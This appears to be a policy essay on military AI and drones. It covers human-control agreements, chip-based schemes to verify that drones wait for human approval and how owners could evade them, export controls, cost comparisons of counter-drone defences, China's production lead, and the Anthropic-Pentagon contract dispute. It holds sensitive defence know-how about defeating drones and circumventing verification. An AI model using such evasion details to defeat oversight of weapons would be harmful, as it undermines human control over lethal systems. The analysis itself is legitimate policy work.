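Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen, separate from these talks. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne, they agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

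Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. But if a person only has to switch the system on to comply, the agreement requires so little of either side that it is a weak test of whether denying rivals advanced AI would hinder a more demanding one.

### Checking what a drone's software does

Arms-control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos or warships, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like one that needs a person's approval to attack. The difference could be a single software setting, which an army could change within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but few armed forces would let them, because the code would show how the weapon finds its targets and how to fool it.

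Some researchers hope that special chips could solve this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design that puts a small security processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. The processor monitors the AI chip and can prove a particular claim to outsiders, such as that a drone requires a human decision before it attacks, ideally without revealing anything else.

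Aarne and Petrie call this use speculative and acknowledge several problems. Nobody has worked out how to turn a promise about human control into a rule that a chip can check. An owner could stop providing proof at any time, or replace the chip with an unrestricted one when a war began. It would also be hard for the chip to detect that it was flying a drone, and harder still to detect whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

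They are more optimistic about catching cheats in the factory. They suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a government has rigged *n* of them, the chance that the testers pick at least one is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

The chance of detection is about 63% if 1,000 devices are rigged and over 99.9% if 10,000 are. Testing suits drones fairly well, because a government would need to rig thousands of them to gain much of an advantage. But testing new devices can't catch an army that swaps the chips later.

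A bigger problem is that the scheme is designed for the most powerful AI chips, and a drone can recognise targets with a processor far below export-control thresholds. A treaty would have to require security processors in a huge number of cheap chips, or in every drone.

Large data centres are easier to monitor than drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might monitor each other's AI development. The table combines its findings on data centres with what Aarne and Petrie write about drones.

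| Claim to check | Could another country check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre has only the chips it declared | Yes, inspectors could count them now | The owner has to let them in |
| Nobody is training a very large model | Probably, after years of research | Developers can split the work among many sites |
| The model that passed a test is the one in use | Partly, with security features on existing chips | Government hackers may be able to defeat them |
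| A drone waits for human approval | Only in theory | The owner can replace the chip or stop providing proof |
| A country hasn't greatly expanded its drone force | Fairly well, without special chips | Civilian drones can become weapons |

The last row may be the most useful for people worried about enormous swarms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could promise to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, which would rule out a massive build-up of drones. Inspectors could watch factories and depots instead of software. Compliance would be hard to verify in China, though, because it could hide a lot of military production inside the world's largest civilian drone industry.

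Chip-based checks are also unlikely to be ready soon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to disguise it. A chip that reliably counts its own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. If work began now, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time the few years that Amodei thinks will be decisive could be over.

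### Using access to chips as a bargaining tool

Denying China advanced chips could help the United States reach an agreement, because it could offer access to them in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's oversight of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. A country could therefore regain access by accepting inspections, an option that current American controls don't give China.

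Belfield points out that the chip industry is unusually easy to control. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers in the world, while the dual-use nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make verification easier, because they keep advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

But the offer is attractive only if China wants the chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. If Beijing would rather do without Nvidia's chips than depend on them, it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors to get more. The agreement also wouldn't cover the small processors in drones.

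### Guns, interceptors, jamming, lasers and microwaves

Defences work no matter who built the drone or where its chips came from, and they don't require a rival's consent. Expensive missiles run out quickly against cheap drones, as the Patriot example showed, so cheap defences are more promising. The costs below are approximate and leave out the price of the weapon that does the shooting.

| Defence | How it stops a drone | Cost per shot | Main limits | Does autonomy weaken it? |
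|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Shells burst nearby and spray it with metal | Up to a few thousand dollars for a burst | Range of a few kilometres | Somewhat, if drones arrive together |
| Interceptor drones | They ram it or explode beside it | $1,000 to $2,500 for Ukrainian models | Need early warning, and struggle to catch fast drones | Somewhat, if drones can dodge |
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns out radio or satellite signals | Almost nothing | Can disrupt friendly signals too | A great deal |
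| Lasers | A beam burns through it | About £10 for Britain's DragonFire | One target at a time, and worse in fog or rain | Somewhat, if drones arrive together |
| Microwaves | A pulse overloads its electronics | About 10 pence for a British prototype | Range of about a kilometre | Very little |

Jamming has been one of the most effective defences in Ukraine. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. A drone that can navigate and find its target without a signal is largely immune to jamming. But both armies also get around jamming without AI, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long optical fibre. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, so it isn't as good as autonomy, but it means that withholding AI from a rival wouldn't keep jamming effective for long.

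Lasers have improved quickly. In November 2025 the British government announced that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour, and ordered it for warships from 2027 under a £316 million contract. The £10 cost per shot covers little more than the electricity. If the weapons in that contract fired 10,000 shots in total over their lifetime, each shot would cost about £31,600, which is still far less than a Patriot missile.

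A laser also has to stay aimed at each drone for a few seconds. Suppose it needs five seconds to destroy one and another second to aim at the next. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 100 seconds to cover the last five kilometres, so one laser could destroy 16 that arrived together. Stopping 100 would take seven lasers, all of them in range and in clear weather. Coordination therefore helps the attacker, though crews can also make ordinary drones arrive together by timing the launches.

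Microwave weapons look best suited to swarms because a single pulse can hit many drones. In an August 2025 demonstration in Indiana, one made by the American company Epirus disabled all 61 drones it faced, 49 of them at once. British soldiers brought down two small swarms in one engagement with a prototype that spring. Both demonstrations used unhardened drones. Attackers could shield the electronics or spread the drones out, and better software could help only with spreading them out.

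Autonomy defeats jamming, but the other defences still mostly work. The harder problem is buying enough of them. A weapon with a range of one kilometre protects a single site, and the United States has many bases, ports and power stations. Defenders also need radar and software to tell drones from birds and assign a weapon to each drone. A lead in AI would help with this, which is a reason to combine defences with keeping advanced AI from rivals. But defences are the better investment against Russia, Iran and militias, because chip controls could withhold little of what their drones use.

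### Does China's lead in production outweigh a lead in AI?

China could probably build far more drones than the United States. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. He estimated that Ukraine and Russia each made roughly four million a year, and thought China could probably make more than twice that number.

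Eight million drones a year is about 22,000 a day. The eleven companies that won the Pentagon's March 2026 orders had four and a half months to deliver about 22,000 in total, and most were late. Taiwan made fewer than 10,000 drones in 2024 and hopes to make 180,000 a year by 2028.

These figures exaggerate China's military advantage. Driscoll was describing what China could make, not what its armed forces buy. Most small drones also couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, unless a ship or a larger aircraft carried them part of the way. The number of long-range drones would matter more in a war over Taiwan, and there are no good public figures for how many China has.

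Better AI can make up for some of the difference in numbers. RUSI estimated in early 2025 that between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. If software made every drone succeed, they would be 2.5 to five times as effective, which is the most that better guidance could achieve. Even at five times the effect, the Army's 50,000 drones would be as effective as 250,000 ordinary ones, against a possible eight million.

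The number of drones therefore matters more than AI while the gap in production is this large. AI would become more important if the gap narrowed, because it multiplies the value of whatever a country can build. For a country building a million drones a year, the same fivefold improvement would be worth another four million. AI may also do things that this calculation leaves out, such as finding hidden targets or planning a whole campaign.

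Supporters of denial can reply that China already has the advantage in numbers, so the United States should at least keep it from making each drone better. But chip controls do little to stop China from training guidance software. If the controls provoked Beijing into withholding magnets or drone parts again, they could reduce American drone production more than they reduced the quality of Chinese drones. Finding other suppliers for these parts would help American production and make denial safer.

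### Building what one denies to others

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing, and talks opened in Geneva at which American diplomats opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons. The United States was trying to stop other countries from getting the AI for such weapons while keeping its own freedom to build them.

This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Countries often refuse to sell weapons they own themselves, and a government can reasonably think that its rival is more likely to start a war. It is inconsistent only if the reason for denying rivals advanced AI is that autonomous weapons are too unreliable or too easy to abuse in anyone's hands, because that reason applies to American weapons too.

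Even a consistent policy can be hard to persuade other countries to support. The United States needs the Netherlands, Japan, Malaysia and others to help enforce its chip controls, and they have less reason to help if the only purpose is American military superiority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Belfield uses as a model, offered civilian nuclear technology to countries without nuclear weapons, along with a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The chip controls don't offer China anything comparable.

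### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same question caused a dispute inside the United States. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its contracts with AI companies should permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose models the military was already using, wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might let a foreign enemy interfere with American systems. The company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions there, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

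The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should determine how the military uses its tools. Officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, so they saw no need for a private company to write its own prohibitions. They also feared that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation. These are serious arguments, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't easily plan to rely on software that might be unavailable in a war.

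Amodei didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading models weren't reliable enough to run them. Tests with simulated drones give some support to his view of the models' reliability, since the language models directing the drones often failed at simple missions. The tests don't show how reliable purpose-built recognition software is, because that is a different technology. Bloomberg reported in March that Anthropic had entered the Pentagon's swarm contest unsuccessfully, proposing that Claude turn a commander's orders into instructions for drones but not choose targets.

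The Pentagon had a stronger case on who should set military policy than on how it treated Anthropic. It could have ended the contract and bought from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar principles on surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI's agreement also shows that one company's contract can give little protection, because the military can switch to a competitor or use an open-weight model.

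### Accountability rules

A law would bind every supplier and the government. In his June essay, Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, especially the systems that coordinate or direct the weapons. That emphasis is sensible because whoever controls the coordinating systems also controls the drones, and a few such systems are easier to supervise than a million drones.

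His proposal that courts might hold an off switch could fail in war, because jamming could block the order to stop. One solution would be for an officer to load each drone before launch with a temporary permission to attack, and the drone would stop attacking when the permission expired. Most small drones fly for less than an hour, so a court or commander could halt the whole force fairly quickly by refusing to issue new permissions. Drones that lie in wait for days would be harder to control this way.

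Such a rule would do more to protect Americans from their own government than to reassure China. Chinese planners couldn't confirm that American drones contained the limit, or that the Pentagon wouldn't remove it in a war. Proving this would take the same kind of tamper-resistant chip that a treaty needs.
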